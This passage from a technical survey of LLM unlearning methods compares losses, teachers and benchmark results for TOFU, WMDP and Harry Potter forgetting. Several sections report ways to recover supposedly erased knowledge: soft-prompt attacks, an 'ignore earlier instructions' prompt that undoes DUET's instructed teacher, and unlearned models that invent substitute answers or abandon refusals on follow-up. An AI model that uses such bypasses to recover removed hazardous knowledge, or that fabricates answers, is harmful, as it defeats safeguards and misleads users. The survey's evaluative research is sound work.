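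On TOFU, with Llama 3.1 8B, rephrasing seemed to fix the failure on small forget sets. When OBLIVIATE had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, its p-value rose from 0.08 with the official data to 0.92 with BiForget, with no loss of utility. For 5 per cent it rose only from 0.05 to 0.21, and for 10 per cent from 0.81 to 0.82. Rephrasing also at least doubles the number of training examples, so the gain may come from extra updates as much as from variety. Each p-value is an average over five runs, and Xu and colleagues do not report the spread. An average of 0.08 could come from one run at 0.4 and four near zero. Even with the official data, 0.08 is much higher than the 2.66 × 10⁻⁷ reported in 2025. The newer model may be easier to unlearn, or the earlier run may have been unlucky.

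## Losses and tests that use outside facts

OBLIVIATE computes its world-fact loss on Wikipedia text, but the loss rewards the student for repeating the original model's mistakes. Other methods use encyclopedic facts more strictly, so any comparison needs to define "factual consistency" first.

### Three meanings of factual consistency

Suppose the original model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. If factual consistency means fidelity to the original model, the student should keep the same probabilities, as OBLIVIATE's loss trains it to do. If it means preserving verified facts near the forgotten one, the developer picks true statements on related subjects, perhaps including that Canberra is the capital, and trains the model to get them right. If it means agreement with a trusted source, someone has to check the model's output against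 that source and mark "Sydney" wrong.

Matching the original model can conflict with agreeing with a trusted source, because a student can pass the look-up only by departing from the original. A trusted source also can't be used to decide what to remove, since it records what is true and most deletion requests concern true information.

### Neighbouring facts from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) builds an unlearning benchmark from two such graphs. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, supplies facts about people, films, companies and countries, and ConceptNet supplies common-sense associations. The benchmark has 212 entities and 1,614 questions about facts to forget.

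For each forgotten fact, a language model (DeepSeek-V3) writes a direct question, two rephrasings of it, and an inverse question that gives the tail and asks for the head. It also writes multi-hop questions that need the fact as one step in a chain, for instance from a film to its director to the director's country. Unlearning trains only on the direct questions, so a correct answer to any other kind shows that the unlearned model can still retrieve the fact that way.

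Dahal and colleagues choose facts to retain that are about the same head entity as the forgotten fact but cannot help to reconstruct it. If the model must forget Einstein's Nobel Prize, the retained facts may include his place of birth but not the place where he received the award. The tail entity of a retained fact must also be more than three links away from the forgotten tail in the graph.

Their unlearning method, NEDS (Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping), adds up to ten neighbouring facts to an NPO-style forgetting term:

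$$L_{\text{NEDS}} = \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right) + \lambda\sum_{n}w_n\left[-\log P_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\right]$$

Here $r$ is again the ratio of the current to the original probability of the forgotten answer, $x_n$ is a question about a neighbouring entity, $y_n$ is its answer, and $w_n$ is the neighbour's weight. The method finds neighbours by collecting facts connected to the target in the graph and keeping those most similar to it in meaning.

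Dahal and colleagues set β to 0.1, which brings the forgetting term close to gradient ascent. When an answer has become a hundred times less likely, the term still has 77 per cent of its initial strength, compared with 2 per cent for β = 1. But they also drop NPO's leading factor of 2/β, so the term starts at a twentieth of gradient ascent's strength. The balance with the neighbour term therefore depends heavily on λ, which their tables of settings for NEDS omit.

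The neighbour term always raises the probability of the listed answer, although they describe it as keeping the model's original likelihood. If the original model gives that answer 0.6, an unchanged student has a loss of 0.51, and a student that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The term therefore trains the student to give the graph's answers, even where the original model disagrees. Wikidata determines the choice of texts, the labels in the loss and the test questions.

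### Inverse and multi-hop questions

The table below shows the results for question-and-answer training. The first three columns give one minus ROUGE-L recall, so higher values mean more forgetting. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model's output contains in the right order. The fourth column gives plain ROUGE-L recall on the retained facts. The "refusal prompt" row is a model with unchanged weights and an instruction to refuse.

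| Model | Method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Retained facts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 | 0 |
| | NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 | 0 |
| | Refusal prompt | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 | 0.715 |
| | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Before | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 | 0 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 | 0 |
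| | NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 | 0 |
| | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0 |

Inverse questions expose the most leakage. The loss makes the model less likely to name the prize when asked about the person, but it does not directly make the model less likely to name the person when asked about the prize. On Mistral, gradient ascent removed nearly every direct answer, but the model still answered inverse questions at least as well as before. On these questions, NEDS did best on Llama but worse than NPO on Mistral.

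The near-perfect multi-hop scores may be too high. A model that never learned who directed a film would still sometimes guess the director's country correctly, because a few countries make most of the famous films. A score of 1.000 leaves no room for such guesses, so it probably reflects over-forgetting. GONE has no model retrained without the facts to check this against, because the facts come from the models' original training.

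The scores for retained facts are also hard to interpret. Gradient ascent has no retention term, yet it raised Mistral's score from 0.653 to 0.834. Part of that rise must come from something other than preserved knowledge, such as a change in the form of the answers, and the same is probably true of NEDS's rise.

Dahal and colleagues also measured the probability that Llama gives to the correct answers. After NEDS, this probability fell only from 0.943 to 0.786 on the forgotten facts, even though the model never produced those answers in the test above. Oddly, gradient ascent raised it to 0.995, which makes the measurement doubtful.

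Two more experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the graph neighbours help. In the first, Dahal and colleagues replaced 80 per cent of the neighbours with random entities more than five links away. The score on retained facts changed little, from 0.882 to 0.894. They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that any true facts would work as well as neighbours. In the same experiment, NEDS with clean neighbours had a forgetting score of 0.062 on direct questions, compared with 1.000 in the main results, so it is unclear what the experiment measured.

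The second experiment used RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, without graph neighbours in the loss. NEDS lowered accuracy on the forgotten people from 79.6 to 50.9 per cent, but accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell, from 90.7 to 57.7 per cent. NPO kept accuracy on neighbouring facts at 86.7 per cent but forgot much less, leaving accuracy on the forgotten people at 69.7 per cent. Dahal and colleagues attribute the drop on neighbouring facts under NEDS to entanglement between the two groups of facts, though the missing neighbour term could also explain it. The retain set in this run came from RWKU's own utility tests, so the good utility scores partly measure performance on training data.

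### Whether cleaner facts give better unlearning

GONE needs someone to list the facts in advance. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) instead get the list from the model that is meant to forget them. They define a concept as an entity plus every triplet that contains it. After unlearning, the model should not produce the entity's name when given the facts, or the facts when given the name.

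The algorithm first asks the original model to describe the target, and keeps those sentences throughout. It then repeats the following steps in every epoch:

1. Ask the *current* model for triplets about the target, such as ("Harry Potter", "defeated", "Voldemort").
2. Have the original model check each triplet, and discard those it rejects.
3. Split each surviving triplet into the part up to the name and the attribute, and lower the probability of the attribute given the name, with gradient ascent or NPO.
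4. Lower the probability of the descriptive sentences in the same way.

The triplets come from the current model, so each round targets the knowledge that remains. The loss has no retention term, so only the quality and focus of the forget set protect other knowledge. Yamashita and colleagues check every five epochs and take the first checkpoint at which the model answers none of the test questions about the target correctly. Zero accuracy on the target therefore partly reflects the stopping rule, and the useful comparison is how much other knowledge the model retains at that point.

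After gradient ascent on the Wikipedia articles of 30 real people, Mistral 7B retained 12.4 per cent of its previous knowledge of other people's attributes. After the triplet method with NPO, it retained 84.5 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 20.6 and 76.8 per cent.

However, GPT-4 judged only 68.6 per cent of Mistral's triplets and 54.9 per cent of Llama's to be correct, so Yamashita and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the checker in step 2. In another variant, they kept the original checker but prompted the model with a list of relation types (birthplace, employer and so on) so that it would list more facts. In the table below, "correct" is the share of triplets that are true, and "coverage" is the share of known facts that the triplets capture. The next two columns give accuracy on other people's names and attributes, and "general" is the average of seven reasoning and knowledge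 benchmarks.

| Model | Variant | Correct | Coverage | Other names | Other attributes | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original model checks | 68.6 | 38.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| | GPT-4o checks | 96.2 | – | 63.8 | 78.9 | 59.8 |
| | Relation list | – | 88.0 | 74.2 | 89.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original model checks | 54.9 | 42.6 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 55.1 |
| | GPT-4o checks | 96.7 | – | 61.8 | 83.1 | 56.7 |
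| | Relation list | – | 87.1 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 57.6 |

All variants removed the target completely. More accurate facts improved Llama's results for other people but worsened Mistral's, while wider coverage improved both models' results, and by more. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that precision matters only up to a threshold, which Mistral had perhaps already passed, but this is a guess based on two models. GPT-4o's correctness scores are probably slightly too high, since a model from the same family graded them.

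*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) suggests why truth may be the wrong filter. For each of 20 TOFU authors, the researchers trained a model on ten of the author's facts, then requested deletion of five. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the probability of the requested answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312. The probability for the five learned but unrequested facts was 0.624, about the same as for facts on unrelated authors (0.658), so the forgetting had not spread to the rest of the person's record. This is consistent with a benefit from covering more of a person's facts in the deletion request.

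In a second run, the model was also asked to forget five true facts per author that it had never seen. The originally requested answers ended at nearly the same probability (0.292), but the probability of facts about unrelated authors fell to 0.412.

GPT-4o can err as a checker by approving a true triplet that the original model would have rejected, or by discarding the model's false claims about the target. Kim and colleagues want to keep those false claims in the forget set, and count a claim as memorised if the model repeats it consistently across samples, whether or not it is true. For someone who has asked for deletion, a false claim that the model repeats may be worse than a true one. Yamashita and colleagues' test would miss such false claims because it checks only for correct facts.

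### Comparing the model's answers with evidence

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside source to decide which parts of the network to edit. The method starts from hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the evidence does not support. It treats the confident ones as traces of overfitted memory and looks for the neurons responsible for them.

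The method retrieves passages from a trusted corpus for each prompt in a pool. It then combines the model's uncertainty with a coverage score for the evidence to pick the 512 prompts most likely to lead to unsupported answers, and samples one answer to each. The coverage score is the retriever's confidence in its top passage relative to the others, so if five equally good passages all contain the answer, coverage is only 0.2, which counts as poor support.

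Every token in the sampled answers then gets a weight:

$$h_t = \sigma\big(a\,(1-\phi_{\text{ref}}) + b\,(1-\bar{p}_t) - c\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The support score $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a verifier model that judges whether any retrieved passage backs the words around the token. The mean probability $\bar{p}_t$ is the token's average over eight runs with some of the network's activations randomly switched off. The method marks tokens with a weight of at least 0.6. With illustrative constants of *a* = *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the weights are:

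| Token | Support | Mean probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, confident | 1 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| True, unlikely | 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| False, confident | 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| False, unlikely | 0 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Zhang and colleagues consider confident false tokens the most informative, but the formula gives more weight to unlikely ones. It can also mark a true word just because the model might easily have chosen another. A later step gives more weight to positions where the model's attention is concentrated, which may partly correct for this.

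True statements that the model recites with confidence get the lowest weight, but most copyright and privacy requests are about such statements. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing accurate content needs a separate signal, such as a policy. In their WMDP experiments, the evidence comes only from non-sensitive sources, which may not support a correct answer about a dangerous subject. The trusted corpus then determines what the model may keep, largely regardless of whether it is true.

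For each marked token, the method multiplies every neuron's activation by the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that activation. It adds up these products and selects the top 1 per cent of neurons in each layer. Each selected neuron gets a gate γ between 0 (unchanged) and 1 (switched off), and training adjusts only the gates:

$$\min_\gamma\ \sum_{\text{marked } t}\log P_\gamma(y_t) + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}\,\|\,P_\gamma\big) + \lambda_1\|\gamma\|_1$$

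The first term is gradient ascent on the marked tokens. The KL term keeps other answers close to the original model's, and the last term keeps the gates small. Ascent can do only limited harm here, since it can switch off at most 1 per cent of the neurons. The evidence and the verifier's score affect this loss only by determining which tokens are marked and which neurons are gated.

Verifier errors make the right neurons harder to find. Zhang and colleagues assume that relevant neurons have a higher average score than others by some gap Δ. If a share α of the marked tokens are not hallucinations, that gap can shrink to (1 − α)Δ − αB, where B bounds how much higher the wrong neurons score on those tokens. With α = 0.3 and B = Δ, only 0.4Δ remains. The number of prompts that guarantees the right selection grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises about sixfold.

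On TOFU with 10 per cent of the authors to forget, Zhang and colleagues' method scores 0.770 on the average of utility and forgetting, compared with 0.747 for the best rival, gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set. A harder test puts a forget question and a retain question in the same prompt and scores the model on answering only the retain question. The method scores 0.253 on this test, ahead of 0.149 for the best rival but far from 1.

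On the WMDP benchmark's auxiliary task, which replaces dangerous knowledge with ordinary subjects, the method cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on economics from 60.2 to 14.2 per cent. The model's accuracy on the economics task's retain questions rose from 45.6 to 52.7 per cent, and its MMLU score fell from 58.6 to 57.2. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so a model that scores 14.2 must still hold information about which option is right.

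These effects are surprisingly large given the reported settings. Training makes one pass over the 512 traces using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. If the gates start at 0 and each trace is one step, no gate can get much beyond 0.1, which would weaken a neuron by a tenth.

### What the model should answer about a gap

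None of the tests above distinguishes a refusal from an invented answer, because neither matches the reference. Dahal and colleagues do count refusals, and they treat NEDS's refusal rate of zero as a sign that the knowledge has been removed rather than hidden. But a model that never refuses and never answers correctly must be producing false answers or nonsense.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) consider made-up answers a failure. One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. After unlearning with RMU, which disrupts internal activations, the model invented a description of the drug. After NPO, it repeated abnormal tokens instead. They call a response about forgotten material dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the material, makes up a substitute, or expresses uncertainty and then drops it when the user asks again.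 SIU's "Jacob Campbell" would count as a made-up substitute.

They ask each question in the forget set, then repeat it with a mild follow-up to any refusal. The score after two rounds is

$$\text{RR2R} = \text{RR}\times\frac{\text{questions refused both times}}{\text{questions refused the first time}}$$

where RR is the share of questions refused the first time. On biosecurity questions from WMDP, the results in per cent were:

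| Model | Refused first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then training on "I don't know" | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR (related to RMU), then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

A model trained directly to say "I don't know" abandons most of its refusals at the first follow-up. When Gu and colleagues used this training without applying RMU first, the model often refused but still chose the correct answers on multiple-choice questions, so it had kept the knowledge.

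ReVa, their alternative, works on the model's internal activations. It takes 20 prompts that the RMU model refuses and extracts an average activation pattern, **r**, for a refusal. It then trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text approach a multiple of that pattern:

$$L_{\text{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|M_\theta(t;x) - c\,\mathbf{r}\big\|^2\right]$$

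Here $M_\theta(t;x)$ is the activation at token $t$ in a chosen layer. The resulting refusals are more stable, but the loss does not depend on whether the model lacks the knowledge, so it would train the same refusals into a model that still had it. The effect is also narrow. With "I don't know" as a fifth multiple-choice option, the RMU model with ReVa picked it only 7.2 per cent of the time.

Even an "I don't know" option can mislead. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO picked it very often when it was listed last. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with "I like the weather in California", the models picked that about as often. With the options in random order, NPO models picked "I don't know" only 19.2 per cent of the time and the weather sentence 17.7 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

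For dangerous knowledge, a stable refusal seems the right target, because the developer has no reason to hide that the subject is restricted. Privacy is harder, because if the model says "I don't know" only about people who asked for deletion, that answer identifies them, as OBLIVIATE's blank answers do. The retrained reference does not help the user either if it guesses a name, as LLaVA does for photographs of strangers. The model would have to say that it does not know, in the same words, about both a deleted person and someone who was never in the data. Gu and colleagues' refusal scores do not cover people who were never in the data.

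### Putting a correctness check into the loss

Every method so far uses the outside source before training computes a gradient. Wikidata supplies labels, GPT-4o filters triplets, and the verifier picks tokens. Checking the model's own answers against a source and minimising the error would be simpler, but that error has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The check works on finished text, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the model's most likely text, and so the result of the check, unchanged.

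The *average* verdict over randomly sampled answers does change smoothly. If $c(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}[c(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\big[c(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training this way is reinforcement learning, which Kim and colleagues list among existing approaches to unlearning. Computing the right-hand side requires only samples, their rewards and the model's gradients, so the checker can be anything from a database to a person.

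The model then learns different things depending on which answers receive the reward. Suppose a model asked about a removed author gives the true name with probability 0.60, an invented name with 0.39 and "I don't know" with 0.01. The table treats each answer as one token and shows how strongly a training step raises or lowers its logit.

| Answer | Probability | Reward for anything but the true name | Reward only for "I don't know" | "I don't know" as a training label |
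|---|---|---|---|---|
| True name | 0.60 | −0.240 | −0.006 | −0.60 |
| Invented name | 0.39 | +0.234 | −0.004 | −0.39 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | +0.006 | +0.010 | +0.99 |

A reward for not matching the source pushes the model almost entirely towards the invented name, which trains it to fabricate. A reward only for admitting ignorance pushes in the right direction, but very weakly, because the model is rewarded only when it happens to produce that answer, here about once in 100 samples. Using the same answer as a training label gives a push about 100 times stronger, but that is the direct training whose refusals failed at the first follow-up.

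A developer can also use the check to build a target distribution. If they remove the answer that the source confirms and scale up the rest, the invented name gets a probability of 0.975, as it would under OBLIVIATE's masked loss. To avoid that, they have to explicitly assign the removed 0.60 to "I don't know", and they can't get that decision from a reference work.

A reward still has an advantage over labels and masks because it can be based on the whole answer. A checker can recognise "the boy who lived" as Harry Potter even if the phrase is not on a list of target tokens. The reward can also cover a follow-up question, so that a refusal gets no reward unless the model also refuses the follow-up. A developer could train on labelled refusals until the model produces them often, then switch to such a reward. None of these papers tests that combination, and every sampled answer would have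 to be checked.

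## Distilling one target instead of balancing opposed terms

Training on a sum of opposed terms settles where their pulls cancel, and the weight λ determines where that is. Suppose gradient ascent and a KL term act on the same name, whose probability is $p_0$ = 0.757 in the original model and $q$ in the current one. The slope of the combined loss with respect to the name's logit is

$$(1-q)+\lambda\,(q-p_0)$$

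which is zero at $q = (\lambda p_0-1)/(\lambda-1)$. With λ = 1.5 the name ends at a probability of 0.27, with λ = 2 at 0.51 and with λ = 5 at 0.70. Below λ = 1.32 there is no resting point and the probability falls towards zero. Nothing in the loss singles out one of these values as correct.

The rival design specifies the prediction $p_T$ that the model should make once it has forgotten, and trains the model's prediction $q$ to match it. For a fixed $p_T$, the gradient of the cross-entropy or KL loss with respect to the logits is $q-p_T$. If the target gives the name a probability of 0.05, training lowers the name's probability to 0.05 and stops there, and raises it again if an update overshoots.

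Such a method still has to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. If some setting of the parameters matches the target on the forget set and the original model everywhere else, it minimizes both loss terms, and therefore their weighted sum for any positive λ. In that case, λ affects the path training takes but not where it ends.

This argument holds only if some set of weights can both forget and retain as required, and if the target is worth matching. The ideal target is a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, but retraining takes too much compute, so each method uses a substitute. Xu and colleagues also use teachers in OBLIVIATE, but they train them on other stories and add the teachers' loss to a separate suppression term. The teachers in the methods below are meant to behave as if they had already forgotten the data.

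### Subtracting a model that knows the books better

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who’s Harry Potter?*, wanted the prediction that Llama 2 7B would make about a Harry Potter passage if it had never read the books. They first train a copy of the model further on the books. A token whose logit rises with this extra reading probably owes its probability to the books, so they lower it by a multiple of the rise:

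$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max\!\big(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Here each $v$ is a vector of logits, "reinforced" refers to the copy with the extra training, and α sets the strength. The maximum with zero means that the formula only ever lowers logits. Take a passage that continues with the name of Harry's friend, four possible tokens and α = 1:

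| | Ron | Hermione | Tom | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforced logits | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Target logits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original probabilities | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Target probabilities | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The target has lost "Ron" but now favours "Hermione", which is just as revealing. A larger α makes this worse, and at α = 2 "Hermione" gets 0.64. If the extra training had also raised "Hermione" by 1, the target would have given each of the three names 0.30. The subtraction therefore works only for names that the reinforced model raises, and that model may raise only the name that appears at that point in the passage.

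Generic replacements deal with this problem. *Who's Harry Potter?* uses a dictionary that maps about 1,500 distinctive terms to ordinary counterparts, such as "Harry" to "Jon". The procedure replaces the terms in a passage, runs the original model on the result, and uses its next-token predictions as targets for the unaltered passage. After "Harry Potter studies", the original model would probably predict "magic". With an ordinary name in place of "Harry Potter", it would predict an ordinary subject, and training transfers that prediction to Harry. The replacements may have more or fewer tokens than the originals, so the procedure has to track which positions correspond. Recurring names also need care, because a naive version would train the model to start a paragraph about Harry and finish it about Jon.

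*Who's Harry Potter?* claimed that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning effectively erased Llama 2 7B's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content, but later tests found that some of the knowledge remained. Training the original model had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model named "Sarah and Tom" and drifted into computer code. Under the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), which alters the numerical vectors that represent the prompt instead of its words, the same model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and gave Sirius Black as Harry's godfather. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) probed for leftover knowledge with ordinary text, including a prompt stating that the model knows everything about the series. The fine-tuning matched the model's predictions to the target on passages from the books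 and did not constrain them after inputs like these.

### Targets built from the model's own output

The reinforced copy is a liability because it has memorized the forget set more thoroughly than any other model. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for this copy by subtracting a fixed number γ from the logit of the token that comes next in the forget set. The student learns the resulting distribution with cross-entropy. In the earlier "Paris" example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, γ = 3 gives "Paris" a target probability of 0.09 and "Lyon" 0.67.

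This target is stable. On GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million weights, Dong and colleagues measured how often the model reproduced three-token sequences from memorised text and how closely its free writing resembled human writing. Before unlearning, the two scores were 0.202 and 0.718. With γ at 3, 10 and 30, memorisation fell to 0.111, 0.019 and 0.013, and writing quality to 0.674, 0.450 and 0.437. Raising γ from 10 to 30 changes little because the token's target probability is already close to zero. At its lower strength, NPO did about as well as UNDIAL with γ at 3 (0.114 and 0.685), but doubling NPO's strength reduced writing quality to 0.026. UNDIAL's weakness is that γ ignores what a model trained without the forget set would have predicted, so the loss suppresses common words as strongly as secret names. A variant restricts the loss to nouns and named entities.

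*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) introduced ELM, one of the baselines that OBLIVIATE narrowly beat on WMDP. ELM builds its target from the model's own classification of text, and low-rank updates shift the output distribution away from text that the model classifies as showing knowledge of the concept. The developer therefore needs neither a list of tokens nor a reinforced copy of the model. If the model doesn't classify a roundabout description as part of the concept, the target presumably stays close to the original prediction. ELM combines this distilled target with retention and coherence losses, so it is still a composite loss.

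### The same model under an instruction

The original model with an instruction placed before the question is a teacher that takes even less work to make. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) prompted Llama 3.2 3B to answer as though it had never known the Harry Potter series. On 500 Harry Potter questions, the answers' word overlap with the reference answers fell from 40.0 to 4.5, and MMLU accuracy did not change. But a prompt to ignore earlier instructions brought the overlap back to 37.6, and anyone who runs an open model can leave the instruction out.

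DUET moves the effect of the instruction into the weights. The student sees the bare question $x$, the teacher sees the instruction $c$ followed by the question, and the loss compares their logits:

$$L=\sum_{x\in D_f\cup D_r}\;\sum_{k\in C_K(x)}\ell\Big(h^{\text{student}}_k(x)-h^{\text{teacher}}_k(c,x)\Big)$$

$C_K(x)$ contains the $K$ tokens with the highest teacher logits, and Zhong and colleagues use $K$ = 1,000. The function ℓ is the Huber loss, which is $d^2/2$ for a gap $d$ of up to 1 and $|d|-\tfrac12$ for larger gaps. Suppose the student gives "Sirius" a logit of 9 and the teacher gives it 3, while the student gives "Unfortunately" 4 and the teacher gives it 10. Each gap of 6 has a loss of 5.5 and a gradient of magnitude 1. With squared error, $d^2$, the gradient would be twelve times as large, so a few extreme gaps would dominate the update.

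The loss applies only to the first token of the answer. Zhong and colleagues argue that this token largely determines the rest, since an answer that starts with "Unfortunately" will usually become a refusal. Training on whole answers gave about the same forgetting but lowered MMLU from 61.5 to 55.9. The method also needs little data. The forget set was 100 questions without answers, totaling 1,319 tokens, whereas the novels have about 1.4 million. The retain set was 100 ordinary questions, which the teacher also sees with the instruction in front.

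The loss does not push tokens outside the teacher's top 1,000 up or down. If "Sirius" drops out of that list, the student forgets it only to the extent that other tokens overtake it. With $K$ = 1, the loss moves a single token, yet overlap on the 500 questions still fell to 5.7, slightly lower than with $K$ = 1,000, although the model lost more of its other knowledge. So most of the forgetting is probably a learned habit of opening with a refusal.

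| Llama 3.2 3B | Harry Potter overlap | Overlap on retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Teacher (original + instruction) | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 75.8 | 36.5 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 36.9 | 85.0 | 60.6 |
| NPO + KL | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| UNDIAL | 29.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 |

On WMDP, DUET cut Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 63.7 to 29.4 per cent while scoring 60.6 on MMLU. RMU with retain data reached 31.9 per cent and scored 57.2 on MMLU. Gradient ascent plus KL left biosecurity accuracy almost unchanged at 62.8 per cent. In both tests, the ascent baselines either collapsed or did almost nothing. An intermediate weight might have done better, so the comparison reflects the difficulty of finding λ as much as the best that a composite loss can do. DUET also worked less well on other models than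 the main table suggests. Harry Potter overlap fell only from 50.4 to 24.6 on Mistral 7B, and from 31.9 to 16.7 on a small Qwen 2.5 model.

*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also uses an instructed teacher, but applies it to every token of an answer that the student has written. If the student starts to give a fact it should forget, the teacher's distribution at each position shows what the teacher would have written next under the instruction, so the target covers the mistakes the student actually makes. On ordinary questions, the same frozen teacher is used without the instruction.

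Pang and colleagues aim for refusal, which pushes overlap with the forgotten answers far below that of a retrained model. With 1 per cent of TOFU to forget, Llama 2 7B's overlap fell to 0.003, whereas the retrained reference scores 0.408 because it still makes sensible guesses. Forget quality on TOFU was 0.014, the best of the methods they compared, and utility was 0.689. With 5 and 10 per cent to forget, forget quality dropped to about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁷. DUET and LEAF-OPD have a well-defined target, but it is a model that declines to answer rather than one that never learned the forgotten material.

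### A target extrapolated from a shrunken model

In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) try to estimate the retrained reference $\theta_r$, which is the base model $\theta_b$ fine-tuned on the retain set alone. Their method, SHIFT, applies where a developer produced a model $\theta_0$ by fine-tuning $\theta_b$ on the forget and retain sets together and still has the base weights.

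The lookahead first moves the weights a fraction ρ of the way back towards the base model ("shrink"), then trains briefly on the retain set ("heal"). Shrinking partly undoes everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Healing restores what the model can relearn from the retain set, so only what it learned solely from the forget set stays missing.

This holds exactly in a model with two weights. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the fine-tuned model is at (4, 2), and the retain set constrains only the first weight. The reference, fine-tuned on the retain set alone, ends at (4, 0) because the retain gradients never move the second weight. With ρ = ½, shrinking the fine-tuned model gives (2, 1), and healing restores the first weight, giving (4, 1). This is halfway from the fine-tuned model to the reference, so doubling the step reaches the reference. Starting from (4, 0), shrinking gives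 (2, 0) and healing returns to (4, 0), so the lookahead leaves the reference unchanged.

Luong and Chen's proposition generalises this to any number of weights. Writing Π for the lookahead, it states

$$\Pi(\theta_0)=\theta_0+\rho\,(\theta_r-\theta_0)$$

and that $\theta_r$ is the only fixed point of Π. The proof assumes the linear regime, in which logits change in strict proportion to the weights:

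$$f(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_b)+J_x(\theta-\theta_b)$$

The matrix $J_x$ contains the sensitivity of each logit to each weight and stays fixed during training. Gradient descent can therefore move the weights only in directions spanned by the training examples' sensitivities, so healing cannot restore anything that the retain set does not support. The proof also assumes that training fits the retain set exactly and that healing runs to convergence.

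Real fine-tuning does not fully satisfy any of these conditions. Luong and Chen measured the deviation on Llama 3.2 1B with 10 per cent of TOFU to forget. The fine-tuned model gave the true tokens of the forget set about 12 times the probability the reference did, and the extrapolated lookahead recovered about 80 per cent of that gap on a logarithmic scale. But the lookahead also made the true tokens about 2.6 times more likely for authors the model had never seen, and longer healing did not remove this drift.

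SHIFT therefore discards the lookahead model and uses only its predictions on the forget set. At each answer position, the teacher is

$$\log p_T = \log p_{\text{now}}+\frac{s}{\rho}\,\big(\log p_{\Pi}-\log p_{\text{now}}\big)$$

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The number $s$ sets how far to extrapolate, and $s$ = 1 is the full step to the estimated reference. Suppose the current model gives three tokens 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the lookahead gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With ρ = ½ and $s$ = 1, the teacher gives 0.20, 0.56 and 0.25. It lowers the memorised token and also says which alternatives should rise. The third token went from 0.02 to 0.25, which shows how extrapolation magnifies small errors. SHIFT caps each change, starts with the smaller step $s$ = ½, and recomputes the lookahead in each of four rounds.

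The loss still has two equally weighted KL terms, one towards the teacher on forget-set answers and one towards the original model $\theta_0$ on the retain set. In the linear regime, the reference makes the same predictions as $\theta_0$ on the retain set, so one set of weights minimises both terms, which the argument for a single target depends on.

Luong and Chen compared SHIFT with eleven other methods on three Llama models and three sizes of forget set. In the table, "distance" is the average absolute gap from the reference on four measures of the forget set. The combined score averages forgetting and utility in a way that penalizes a low value of either.

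| Method | Distance from reference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0.637 |
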